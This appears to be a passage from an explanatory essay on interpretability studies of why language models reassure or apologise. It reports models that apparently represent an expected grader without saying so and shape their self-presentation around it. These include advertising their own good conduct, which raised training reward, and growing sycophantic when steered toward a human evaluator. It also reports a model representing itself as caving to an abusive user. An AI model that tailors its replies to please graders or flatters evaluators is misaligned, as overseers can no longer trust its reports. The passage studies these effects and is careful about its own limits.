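Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 looked for representations of a grader in the activations, using a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. It checked the results with linear probes. In some coding tasks, a version of the model often represented that something would grade its work, usually without mentioning this in its text. These representations became more common during training.

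Anthropic then steered the model away from its representations of being judged. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions, and its training reward fell. Like an apology, these habits affect how a reply comes across more than what it contains, so the experiment shows that a representation of being judged can influence how a model presents itself.

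The experiments don't show that representations of a grader also drive apologies to users, because they covered only coding and tested a version that differed from the final model. These representations were also much less common in records of ordinary use inside the company, so a habit that persists there must depend at least partly on something else. When Anthropic made the training tasks look more like ordinary use, the habits became rarer even though representations of the grader declined only modestly.

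*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 forum post, describes the experiment most relevant to reassurance. It used 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that a script would check the answer, and the other said that a human would evaluate it. The difference in activations between the two gave a direction for steering Qwen3.6-27B. Steering towards the human evaluator made the model more sycophantic on three benchmarks, and some of its answers to maths problems turned into warm conversation. This result would follow from the strategic explanation if the model expects people to reward warmth.

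The post lists the sycophancy results among its less certain findings, and the direction mixes several things. A reader who recreated the direction found that it reflected what the evaluator rewards (exact correctness or overall quality) slightly more than whether the evaluator was a machine or a person. It also overlapped somewhat with a direction for mechanical or warm style, so style alone could explain part of the extra warmth. The post favours a broader change of persona as the explanation, because an expectation about rewards would not explain why the model became more ruthless when steered towards automated grading.

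None of these directions represents what a particular user will approve of. The "human" in the forum post is an anonymous evaluator, and the graders in the coding studies are programs or models. The attributes that Holmov and colleagues extracted come closer, since they include whether a user wants the truth or only confirmation, but the refusal test did not measure how that attribute affects reassurance.

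One example in Anthropic's report does concern an individual user, a writer who became furious with Claude Mythos 5 over errors in a draft and repeatedly insulted it. In its written reasoning, the model called the complaints legitimate. The tool that translates activations into text described an abusive or manipulative user and an assistant that "has been caving to pressure", although neither side had used words like these. If the description is accurate, the network represented both the user's conduct and its own tendency to give way. But the tool's descriptions sometimes include false details, and Anthropic did not edit the activations in this example to test whether the model would then have resisted the pressure.
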